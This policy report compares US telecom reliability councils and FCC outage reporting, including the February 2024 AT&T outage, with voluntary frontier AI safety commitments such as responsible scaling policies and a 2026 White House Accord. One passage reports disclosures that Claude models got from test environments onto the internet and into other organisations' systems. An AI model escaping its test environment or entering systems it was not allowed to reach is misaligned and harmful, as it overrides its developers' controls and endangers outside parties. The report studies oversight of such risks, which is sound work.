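# Telecom reliability councils as a model for voluntary frontier AI safety commitments

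## What are the telecom reliability councils and the AI safety commitments?

The US telecom reliability councils are a series of advisory committees that since 1992 have written voluntary practices for keeping communications networks running. They advise the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, wireless, cable and broadcast services, and many of their members work for companies that the FCC regulates. Frontier AI safety commitments are promises by the companies that train the most capable AI models to, among other things, test new models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft and misuse. Companies have made these promises since 2023, individually, through an industry body and in agreements with governments.

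Companies in both fields can decline to follow their peers' recommendations. But telephone carriers must report major network failures to the FCC, which gives the regulator an ongoing record to compare with the voluntary practices. Frontier AI developers made most of their commitments before any US law required them to report model failures. Whether telecom's experience is a useful guide for AI depends largely on how much that experience relied on mandatory failure reports.

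### From the telephone failures of 1990 to CSRIC X

In 1992, after a series of telephone outages, the FCC set up the first council, the Network Reliability Council, and required carriers to report large outages. On 15 January 1990 a software fault had spread through AT&T's long-distance switches, and about half the calls on the network failed over about nine hours. In the summer of 1991 faults in signalling software, which tells switches how to route calls, cut off millions of local customers in Washington, Los Angeles and other cities. That September a power failure at an AT&T switching centre in New York cut off air traffic control lines as well as ordinary calls.

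The council was legally a federal advisory committee. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, a US agency can set up such a committee to get outside advice, provided the committee meets in public and has a balanced membership. The committee can only make recommendations, and the FCC has to adopt a rule itself to make any of them binding.

The FCC later renamed the body the Network Reliability and Interoperability Council (NRIC) and kept renewing it with new tasks until December 2005. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, FCC chairman Michael Powell chartered the sixth NRIC to work on homeland security. By March 2003, according to NRIC (2003), that council had submitted six lists of practices, 478 in all, on physical security, cyber security, disaster recovery and public safety. They ranged from putting emergency operations centres in different places to managing fuel tanks for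 backup power.

In 2007 the FCC established the Communications Security, Reliability and Interoperability Council (CSRIC), which replaced NRIC and a parallel council for the media industry. The FCC numbers each council by its charter. The current one, CSRIC X, has a charter that runs through 25 March 2028 (Federal Register, 2026). The FCC (2026) has given it six tasks, including the security of submarine cables and the common causes of "sunny day" outages, which are failures not caused by a storm or other disaster.

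The councils' main product is a catalogue of best practices. Each is a numbered, voluntary recommendation that industry experts have agreed on. ATIS, the telecom standards body that maintains a database of them, counts over 800 from the NRIC years and over 200 new ones since 2007. Anyone can search the FCC's public dataset, *CSRIC Best Practices*, by network type, industry role, priority level and number. *Improving 911 Reliability* (2013), an FCC order on emergency-call networks, describes a "critical" practice as one that significantly reduces the potential for a catastrophic failure of critical communications. The "highly important" level includes practices that make an emergency call more likely to get through.

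### Voluntary practices and mandatory reports

In the same order, the FCC said it worked with companies on the catalogue's voluntary practices and used outage reports to judge how effective those practices were. Carriers must file an outage report when a service failure passes a set size. The FCC presumes these reports are confidential, to protect sensitive and proprietary information about the networks.

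The industry argues that the practices should stay voluntary because companies differ. ATIS says it would be very impractical, if not impossible, to identify which practices every company should have to follow, and that mandates would interfere with pricing and with the coexistence of old and new technologies. It quotes the first council: "Not every recommendation will be appropriate for every company in every circumstance". ATIS represents companies that would bear the cost of a mandate, but its point about variety is fair for a catalogue of a thousand items that covers wireless, cable and satellite firms as well as telephone companies. It is a weaker argument against requiring a few practices from one kind of company.

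The FCC noted that because the councils work by consensus, their practices generally involve things that providers say they already do consistently. The catalogue of practices is therefore better evidence of what competent carriers do than of what the councils changed.

FCC staff issued public reminders in March 2010 and on 6 June 2012, after outage trends suggested that companies were neglecting emergency-call practices. Later that June, a windstorm left millions of Americans without 911, the US emergency number. In 2013 the FCC created a yearly certification based on some of these practices. Companies sign a statement to the FCC that they follow those practices or an adequate alternative.

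### The AI commitments

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data, and people can adapt them to many uses. Frontier developers are the companies that train frontier models. Much of the difficulty in applying lessons from telecom to AI arises because the definition of a frontier model depends on what the model could do, whereas a telecom outage has already happened.

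The main commitments came in this order:

- July 2023, White House commitments: seven AI companies promised the Biden administration to test models before release, protect them from theft and share information about risks.
- July 2023, Frontier Model Forum: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a non-profit body to write shared safety guidance.
- From September 2023, company safety frameworks: Anthropic, then OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published documents on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.
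- May 2024, Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments: sixteen companies promised, at a summit in South Korea, to publish such frameworks and to hold back models whose severe risks they could not keep within set limits.
- September 2026, White House Accord: six companies signed a pledge with President Trump on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight.

The 2023 commitments reached well beyond frontier developers. The second group of signatories included Adobe, IBM and Palantir, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the government's fact sheet. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) records that Apple signed in July 2024, which brought the number to 16. The Accord has a narrower membership and is more specific about controls. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its signatories as the heads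 of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. It created no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

Most of the harms at issue are ones a telephone regulator never had to consider. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives priority to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and to advanced cyber attacks. The usual worry is that someone will use a model to do something they otherwise couldn't, such as make a pathogen. The Forum's members also share information about model autonomy, the capacity of a model to act without human direction. The Accord covers a related danger, models that hack or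 access technical systems in ways their developers did not intend. Mascellino connects that wording with several disclosures by AI developers. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got from test environments onto the internet and into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own.

The Frontier Model Forum is the AI arrangement closest to a standing council. It is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year and a board of six people from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By the end of July 2026, its *Publications* page listed eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects from biosafety thresholds to incident reporting. Its membership does not match that of the Accord: Amazon and Microsoft had board seats but did not sign, while xAI and Nvidia signed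 but had no seat. A telecom carrier can find its industry's recommendations in one catalogue, whereas a frontier developer has its own framework, the Forum's guidance and any promises it has made to governments.

### Five points of comparison

The most visible difference is who does the drafting. CSRIC's working groups report to the full council, which includes emergency-call officials, disability organisations and federal agencies alongside AT&T, Verizon and the equipment makers. Each frontier developer writes its own safety framework, and the developers fund the Forum, which issues guidance, though it consults outside experts. The Accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. A few months before they signed, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argued that any such process should include government and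 civil society.

Verification means that someone other than the company checks whether it follows a practice. For most of the telecom catalogue, the FCC has had only indirect evidence from outage data, which help it gauge whether companies have implemented practices in certain circumstances or service areas. The Accord is more ambitious on paper because it calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models while they are running, compares four scenarios and finds industry self-regulation the weakest. Self-regulation supports most of the measures the study examines but blocks three, each of which depends on a company attesting to some fact about its systems. Such an attestation means little unless a trusted third party confirms it. The study assumes self-regulation with no independent certifier, so its rating fits the 2023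 commitments better than it fits an Accord whose signatories do hire credible auditors.

A regulator or an industry body may also want to know the adoption rate, which is the share of applicable practices that a company or an industry has put in place. Telecom's practices provide a basis for calculating this rate because they are numbered and the database sorts them by the kind of company they apply to. Frontier developers have no common numbered list. Two developers can each keep every promise in their own frameworks and still do quite different things, so counting kept promises would not produce comparable rates.

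The telecom system is strongest at failure reporting. An outage has a start time and affects a number of users that the carrier can estimate, and the carrier is required to report it. Member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The Forum describes the agreement as the first of its kind, but it is among companies, and no regulator collects reports from all of them. It is also unclear what an AI developer should count as a failure, and a model might help a user toward a weapon without leaving any sign for the developer to notice.

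In telecom, only particular voluntary practices have been codified, or turned into legal duties, most clearly in the emergency-call rules of 2013. The Accord's signatories accepted that codifying its measures "may eventually make sense", in Mascellino's paraphrase. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US government's telecom policy agency, has been firmer. Its *Learning from Other Models*, a review of what AI policy could take from other sectors, recommended that federal policy "not lean entirely on purely voluntary best practices" and that some accountability measures be compulsory, in proportion to risk.

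### Earlier comparisons

No published work appears to compare the reliability councils with frontier AI commitments at length. The closest is *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025), which compares the AI industry's voluntary bodies with those of aviation and nuclear power. It concludes that such initiatives can serve an important function because the firms hold much of the expertise. Other writers have looked to sectors with stronger government oversight. CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* recommends the mandatory reliability standards of the US electric grid as a model, and the Cato Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page discusses the securities industry's self-regulator, which writes and enforces rules under a federal commission's supervision.

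Most writing on telecom and AI together addresses a different question from this report's. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) draws lessons from the Telecommunications Act of 1996 about competition and control of bottlenecks. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of India, proposes mandatory reports of AI failures inside telecom networks. Communications Daily reported in *Carr: AI Emerging as a Top Priority for FCC and Broader Trump Administration* (2025) that CSRIC had approved a study of the threats AI poses to the networks the council advises on.

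A comparison therefore has to combine two bodies of evidence. The telecom evidence includes three decades of council reports, FCC orders and outage data. The AI evidence covers about three years and consists largely of companies' promises and outsiders' assessments of them. Tom Wheeler has worked on both telecom and AI. He chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017 (Brookings, *Tom Wheeler*), including when it adopted the emergency-call rules. In October 2026 he objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that the Accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

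## Who writes the practices, and who can rewrite them?

Companies have a large say in the wording of voluntary practices in both telecom and AI. A telephone carrier shares that say with the other members of a council. Once the council has adopted a practice, the carrier can ignore it but cannot change it. A frontier developer writes its own safety framework and can change it whenever its board agrees.

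### From charter to catalogue

A telecom practice begins when the FCC charters a council, usually for two years, and gives it tasks. The council divides into working groups by topic. According to the FCC's 2013 order on emergency calls, the working groups make recommendations and the full council decides whether to adopt them. The process works by consensus, and adopted practices go into the catalogue.

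Under ATIS's rules, each practice takes the form "who should do what". The "who" is a type of implementer, such as a service provider, network operator, equipment supplier or property manager, and the "what" is the action, which the drafters may soften with a word such as "consider". In this form, the sixth NRIC's advice on emergency operations centres would read roughly, "Network operators should put their emergency operations centres in different places."

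The other rules concern content. A practice should contain a single idea, address a class of problems rather than a one-time failure, and avoid endorsing a commercial product, service or document. Experts have to reach consensus on it after rigorous deliberation, and a broad set of stakeholders has to confirm it. The drafters should not assume that it suits every company or imply that it is mandatory. ATIS also wants every practice to be "proven through actual implementation".

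Practices have one of three priority grades, and a practice needs to meet only one of a grade's standards to qualify:

- **Critical:** the practice significantly reduces the chance of a catastrophic failure, makes serious outages shorter or milder, or stops a failure from spreading to neighbouring areas. Practices that affect critical networks of every size also qualify, as do those that preserve priority communications for disaster responders.
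- **Highly important:** the practice makes an emergency call more likely to reach the right answering centre, helps disaster responders' calls and messages get through, or helps operators detect trouble. The grade also covers practices that have improved reliability where companies used them but that may not suit every network.
- **Important:** the practice supports sound maintenance without meeting a higher standard, or is common sense that companies generally adopt.

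The grades mostly rank practices by how much harm they could prevent. A carrier that cannot afford to implement every practice at once can use the grades to decide which to implement first.

### The consensus floor

ATIS opposes mandates partly because companies vary and partly because compulsory use would be inconsistent with the purpose of the practices. The drafting rules support the second argument. A sentence that begins "Network operators should consider" gives an engineer something to think about, but it would require almost nothing as a legal duty, because a company could comply by considering the action and rejecting it.

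The FCC faced this difficulty in 2013, when it based rules on CSRIC's emergency-call practices. It refined the wording and added guidance on how to apply the practices to 911 networks. It also accepted adequate alternatives and let companies explain why a requirement did not fit their networks. ATIS could fairly say that the FCC had accepted much of its argument about variety among networks. Mandates might also harm the drafting of new practices. If any practice could become mandatory, companies would have a reason to send lawyers to the working groups and agree to less.

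That last argument depends on companies agreeing to a lot when nothing binds them. The FCC's remark that council practices generally cover what providers say they already do suggests that companies often don't. A body that works by consensus can adopt only what its members will accept, and current practice is the easiest for them to accept. The catalogue then records the least that its authors could agree on. ATIS's own rules also favor current practice. If a practice needs proof from actual use, some company must already have adopted it, and the "important" grade expressly includes what companies generally do anyway.

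A floor is still useful. A new or small carrier can use it to learn what established carriers do, and FCC staff can cite it when outages suggest neglect. It can also set a higher standard than companies actually meet. After the June 2012 windstorm, FCC staff concluded that companies could have reduced or avoided many of the 911 failures by following best practices and sound engineering. The written practices were adequate in those cases, but some companies had not followed them.

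### Four ways of drafting AI commitments

No competitor has to agree to a developer's own safety framework, so it can go beyond what all of them would accept. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy consisted largely of conditional promises: if a model passed a certain level of dangerous capability, Anthropic would introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was harder to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

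Anthropic hoped that competitors would adopt policies similar to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and many did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies with comparable frameworks. Anthropic acting alone moved the industry further than a committee of all twelve companies might have, although each company kept control of its own text.

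The Frontier Model Forum's guidance is the closest thing in AI to a council's output. The Forum published issue briefs on the components of safety frameworks in November 2024 and on their thresholds in February 2025. Eight of its eighteen issue briefs have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in their titles. Those labels are accurate for a young field, but the guidance falls well short of ATIS's standard of proof. The Forum probably has a consensus floor too, because the companies that follow its guidance also fund it and fill its board.

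Companies have also agreed on commitments with governments. A company cannot reword these alone, but they tend to be general. The Seoul commitments, announced by the British and South Korean governments in May 2024, left each company to set its own risk thresholds and explain them in its own framework.

The White House Accord is shorter still. President Trump posted it online as two pages, one of them for signatures. The six companies agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino describes as follows:

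1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, among others.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
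4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The Accord has no list of specific controls for an auditor to check, so for now each company has to choose its own. The signatories' regular meetings on best practices could produce one. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the pledge was "a start", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump said he might set up a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He did not name any members, so it is unclear whether people from outside the industry would have a say.

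Independent experts wrote the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The European Commission's AI Office had appointed them to chair the working groups. About a thousand companies, academics, civil-society groups and others could comment on successive drafts, and AI developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Companies could argue against a passage but could not block it. Signing the code is voluntary, though signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Independent chairs can therefore write commitments that go beyond current practice, but they risk losing signatories if they go far beyond it.

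### The unpublished US review framework

In the summer of 2026, AI companies also influenced a US government text that the public has not seen. On 2 June Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. He had called off an earlier version in May. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes that version as proposing 90 days of mandatory testing, whereas Gizmodo, which quotes from the draft, treats it as voluntary. Gizmodo also relays a Politico report that David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser, had taken the industry's concerns directly to Trump, including the concern that a voluntary framework might someday become something stricter.

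It is harder to establish how much of the framework itself the companies wrote. Data Privacy and Security Insider, a law-firm blog, says the Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three "jointly submitted edits". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported only that the three had given the administration feedback on a draft. It is reasonably clear that they commented before the text was final, but the claim of joint edits rests on a second-hand account. Without seeing the framework, outsiders cannot tell which suggestions the White House accepted.

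Telecom companies also help draft their own practices, so the AI companies' involvement is not unusual, but the secrecy is. A CSRIC working group may draft in private, but the full council has to consider the result at a public meeting, and anyone can then read it. The White House went through the AI framework with companies at a staff-level meeting on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies without an invitation still did not know what the framework contained. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies had attended. Some of those left out make open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and they worry that customers will turn to closed models that appear to have government approval.

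On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, asked Trump to publish the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that national security might justify withholding some portions, but warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. The warning would apply even if the three companies' suggestions were all sensible, because smaller competitors had no chance to check them.

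### Who can change the text

When a telecom council edits a practice, it changes the text for the whole industry. The practice's number identifies the latest council, the council that last edited the text, and the subject. For example, a number beginning 7-6-8 belongs to a cyber security practice that the sixth council last edited and that was still in the catalogue under the seventh. A carrier can stop following a practice, but doing so does not change the text.

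A developer in the same position can instead change the text. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the employee responsible for carrying out the policy propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and list the differences. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. On 2 December 2026, it still listed the July version as the latest.

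Some of the changes were narrow. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define its tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It said keeping the promise would add unnecessary complexity because dangerous capabilities do not fall into neat levels. In May 2025 it decided that its ASL-3 security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. It reasoned that few employees could do so and that the dangers ASL-3 addressed did not depend much on theft. Anthropic made this change in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model.

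The February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, went much further. It dropped Anthropic's commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. That commitment had implied a pause if Anthropic could not build the safeguards in time. Some of the strictest measures, including security against theft by state-level attackers, became recommendations for the whole industry.

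Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and laboratory trials of biological risk took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet some of the higher requirements alone. Anthropic added in the policy that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

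Anthropic replaced the old promise with one to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a roadmap of safety goals. It describes the goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. It has since tightened some of these arrangements and loosened others. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it stopped promising to show the complete reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees.

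Many critics saw the February rewrite as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many people had relied on the earlier promises when making important decisions. Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. But they also pointed out that, from its second version on, the old policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. On balance, they preferred an open admission of constraints to a promise the company would not keep. That is a reasonable defence of the decision to revise, but it does little for the people who had believed the original promise, and Williams and Freund accept that Anthropic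 had failed to correct their impression.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, announce any adjustment, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, saying that its usage rules and other policies were a better way to handle it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company had also dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models and had left this out of its list of changes.

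Adler's complaint shows why a complete change log matters. Anthropic's is detailed enough for outsiders to compare one promise with the next. In that respect Anthropic has been more open than a carrier has to be, since a carrier can abandon a best practice without telling the public. But the telecom catalogue provides a fixed text against which someone can later judge the carrier's conduct. A developer that misses its own standard can lower it, and evidence of the shortfall then remains only in old versions of the document.

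A shared text might also ease the competitive pressure that both companies cite, because no single developer could gain an advantage by rewriting it. Anthropic accepts much of this. In its current policy, it favours having third parties judge whether each developer has made an adequate case for safety. It suggests that standards bodies and auditors might do this voluntarily until governments arrange it.

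### A Seoul commitment in telecom form

The Seoul signatories' promise to hold back dangerous models might read like this in ATIS's form: "Frontier developers should not develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its severe risks below their published thresholds." Most of ATIS's rules are easy to apply to this wording.

| ATIS rule | Result for the Seoul commitment |
|---|---|
| "Who should do what" | Passes. "Frontier developers" is a type of implementer, like "network operators". |
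| One idea per practice | Fails. Developing a model and deploying it are separate decisions, so the sentence needs splitting. |
| A class of problems | Passes. It covers any severe risk for which a company has set a threshold. |
| No products | Passes. |
| Consensus and broad confirmation | Passes in part. Companies and governments backed it, but ATIS also expects a broad set of stakeholders to confirm a practice. |
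| No implied mandate | Passes once "should" replaces the language of commitment. |

Replacing the Seoul text's promises with recommendations removes some of its force. A company can decline a recommendation without breaking its word, which it could not do if it had promised to hold back a dangerous model and then released it.

Proof through implementation is a much harder test to pass. A developer would need to have found a model above its threshold, failed to reduce the risk and held the model back, with results that others could examine. Anthropic's experience supports a milder practice. When Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. A telecom drafter could word this practice as "Frontier developers should apply the safeguards for a capability threshold when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed it."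 Anthropic has maintained ASL-3 safeguards since May 2025 and reports that the cost was reasonable. This is good evidence that the practice is feasible, but not that it has prevented an attack.

The promise to stop has no comparable record. Anthropic withdrew its own version in February 2026 and said that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers continued, had not yet arisen. A council that applied ATIS's rule strictly would therefore accept a precaution that a developer already takes but reject the commitment meant for the worst case. The agreed minimum would be weakest where the possible harm is greatest. The rule is less of a problem in telecom, where equipment fails often enough for carriers to try out many remedies.

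An AI council could accept test results in place of operating experience for some practices. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system to look for ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. It compared the results with those of the bug bounties it ran between April and September 2026, which rewarded outsiders for finding flaws. A developer can run that kind of comparison before a real attacker appears. It would be far harder to test in advance whether a company's managers would give up a profitable release.

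## Who checks that the practices are followed?

Nobody outside a telephone carrier routinely checks whether the carrier follows the councils' practices. The main exception is emergency-call networks, where companies certify some practices to the FCC every year. Elsewhere, a carrier can follow a practice, reject it, or adopt it only on paper, and it does not have to tell the FCC which. The FCC usually learns that a carrier did not follow a practice after a network has failed.

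Frontier developers undergo more kinds of checks, some of them before a model's release. But the developers have mostly decided who checks them and what the checkers may see.

### Reminders from the FCC

FCC staff can put some pressure on carriers without a rule. They work with companies on the voluntary practices and can talk to one privately after a run of similar failures. Such contacts leave little public record, so outsiders cannot judge how often carriers change anything as a result.

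The FCC publishes its reminders, including *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Voluntary Adoption of Network Reliability* (2017), which was aimed at small and rural carriers. Staff reviewed five years of outage reports from every provider except the nationwide ones. In their final outage reports, the carriers had named practices that might have prevented the failure if followed. The FCC published the 23 named most often. Nine deal wholly or mainly with electric power, such as putting generators at cell sites and arranging fuel supplies before a hurricane. Another is to make test calls to emergency centres after repairing a fault.

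This exercise came closer to a check than the other reminders because carriers admitted specific gaps, but it still depended on their honesty. It also covered only carriers that had suffered a reportable outage, so a company that neglected its generators but avoided an outage because the winter was mild would not have appeared in the data.

In November 2020 the FCC sent the whole industry a notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2020), which drew on that year's major outages, including one at T-Mobile in June. It advised carriers to keep spare equipment ready, test network changes in a laboratory first and make sure that a single fault could not cut supposedly separate circuits. The FCC had sent similar reminders in 2018 and 2019, and acknowledged that it was repeating some of the advice. Neither the 2017 nor the 2020 notice required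 carriers to reply, so the notices alone did not show the FCC who had followed the advice.

### The AT&T outage of February 2024

At 2:42 a.m. Central time on 22 February 2024, an AT&T Mobility employee connected new equipment to the company's wireless network during routine overnight maintenance. Another employee had misconfigured it. Neighbouring equipment passed the error on, and the network went into a protective mode that disconnected every device to stop the fault from spreading. By 2:45 a.m., AT&T's voice and 5G data services were down across the country.

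The FCC's July investigation report, *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage* (2024), found that the outage lasted at least twelve hours. It affected more than 125 million registered devices in all 50 states, blocked more than 92 million voice calls and kept more than 25,000 calls to 911 from reaching an emergency centre. It also cut off FirstNet, the network that AT&T runs for police, firefighters and other emergency workers. A memorandum by the Department of Commerce's inspector general, *February 2024 FirstNet Authority's NPSBN Outage Raised a Significant Risk* (2024), warned of the danger to first responders' readiness across the country.

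AT&T took nearly two hours to reverse the change. Most of the remaining delay occurred because every phone tried to register with the network at once, and the registration systems could not handle the load. AT&T prioritized FirstNet and restored its infrastructure by 5 a.m., but did not begin notifying FirstNet customers until 5:53. Registrations returned to normal at 12:30 p.m., but calls continued to fail for several more hours.

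AT&T's public statements that day described a milder outage. At 7:05 a.m. it said that some customers were having interruptions. That may have been accurate at the time, since AT&T reported that three-quarters of its customers had access by about 5 a.m., according to the Congressional Research Service's *AT&T Network Outage* (2024). But AT&T did not mention that everyone had lost service earlier. At 2:10 p.m. it announced that it had restored wireless service to all affected customers, but the FCC found that some 911 calls failed throughout the afternoon.

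That evening AT&T attributed the outage to an incorrect process during a network expansion and ruled out a cyberattack. FCC staff spent the following months reading AT&T's outage reports and written answers and interviewing its employees. They agreed that an employee's error was the direct cause, but they also found out why nothing had stopped it:

- AT&T's own procedures required a colleague to review the new equipment's configuration, and no such review took place.
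- AT&T had no effective control to stop an employee from loading a change that nobody had approved.
- Laboratory tests did not reveal the faulty configuration, and any tests after installation failed to catch it.
- Neighbouring equipment lacked a setting that would have contained the error and prevented the outage.

Within 48 hours, AT&T had scanned its network for other equipment without that setting and corrected that equipment. It later blocked maintenance work unless there was confirmation that the required reviews had taken place. The speed of the first repair suggests that the safeguard was not especially hard to install, but AT&T had apparently not looked for the gap before it caused a national outage.

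### What the reminder of November 2024 left out

On 20 November 2024 the FCC reminded the industry of six council practices. FCC staff judged in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024) that AT&T could probably have prevented or reduced the outage by following the councils' advice. All six practices had existed for almost a decade or more. The FCC did not say how each one applied to AT&T, but its July report explains most of this.

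| Practice | Advice | What the FCC found at AT&T |
|---|---|---|
| 0615 | Verify complex changes before making them, and test afterwards | Nobody caught the fault before installation, and any later tests were inadequate |
| 0559 | Consider trying changes in a laboratory that simulates the network and its load | Laboratory tests did not reveal the fault |
| 0590 | Write and update procedures for changes to core equipment | AT&T had procedures, but its employees did not follow them |
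| 0418 | Have a documented plan for undoing a change | AT&T undid the change in close to two hours |
| 0574 | Manage 911 equipment so as to restore service quickly | Some 911 calls failed throughout the afternoon |
| 5196 | Make sure that contractors and suppliers' staff follow current procedures | AT&T's own employees made the errors |

The first two practices closely fit the outage. The last fits poorly because it concerns outside workers, though the FCC used it to make a wider point about supervision. None of the six practices expressly calls for peer review, which AT&T required of itself and which the FCC thought should have stopped the change.

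If an inspector had asked AT&T in advance whether it had a procedure for changing core equipment, the company would have shown them a good one that included peer review. To discover the weakness, the inspector would have had to sample recent changes and ask to see the review for each. Few voluntary systems give an outsider the right to do that, and the councils' system doesn't.

Three of the six practices had also appeared in the earlier reminders. In 2017 the FCC recommended that small carriers supervise their contractors, and in 2020 it recommended laboratory testing to the whole industry. It recommended managing 911 equipment both times. This repetition does not establish that carriers ignore reminders, because the FCC issues reminders in response to outages, and the outages that a reminder prevents leave no record. But AT&T's case does show that the FCC can remind every carrier about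 laboratory testing and one of the largest networks can still be exposed to a fault that better testing should have found.

Missing a practice does not in itself break an FCC rule. FCC staff referred the February outage to the agency's Enforcement Bureau for possible breaches of the binding rules on outage reporting and emergency calls. The referral had produced no penalty by the time RCR Wireless reported on settlements the following month in *FCC settles network outage issues with AT&T, Altice*.

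One of those settlements did involve AT&T, but it concerned an outage in August 2023 that lasted 74 minutes and blocked more than 400 emergency calls. The FCC's *In the Matter of AT&T Enterprises, LLC* (2024) describes an investigation into whether AT&T had failed to deliver those calls and to notify emergency centres in time. Charter, a cable company, had agreed in July 2024 to pay $15 million after failing to report three outages and hundreds of maintenance-related ones that affected 911 service, according to tlp.law's *FCC Enters into $15M Consent Decree with Charter for Outage Reporting Violations* (2024). The FCC could penalise Charter for failing to report outages, but it had no comparable power over a carrier that reported every outage promptly while neglecting the practices that might have prevented them.

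### The 2015 plan for voluntary assurance

The FCC once asked the industry to design a check that would work before a failure. In June 2014 Tom Wheeler, then its chairman, told the industry to take more responsibility for cyber security. He did not want to write detailed rules, saying that regulators "cannot hope to keep up if we adopt a prescriptive regulatory approach". He offered telecom companies something close to the self-oversight he later criticised in the White House Accord, provided they could show the FCC and the public that it worked.

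A CSRIC working group of more than 100 cyber security professionals spent a year on this question. The FCC wanted assurances that relied on meaningful indicators, that each company could tailor to its own risks, and that people inside and outside the company could assess. The group based its plan on a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US standards agency. It went through the framework's 98 subcategories for each of five parts of the industry, from broadcasters to satellite operators.

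CSRIC's *Cybersecurity Risk Management and Best Practices* (2015) proposed three mechanisms. Companies that agreed to take part would meet the FCC and the Department of Homeland Security in confidence to explain how they managed cyber risks and dealt with attacks. The industry's coordinating council would add a cybersecurity section to its annual report to the government. Companies would also join a Homeland Security programme that promoted the NIST framework.

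Only the meetings would have let an outsider examine a particular company, because the annual report was to describe whole segments of the industry and the Homeland Security programme was educational. Officials at the meetings would have relied on what the company told them, since the plan's summary of the meetings includes no inspection of systems or testing of samples. A company in AT&T's position could have truthfully described a peer-review procedure that its engineers sometimes skipped.

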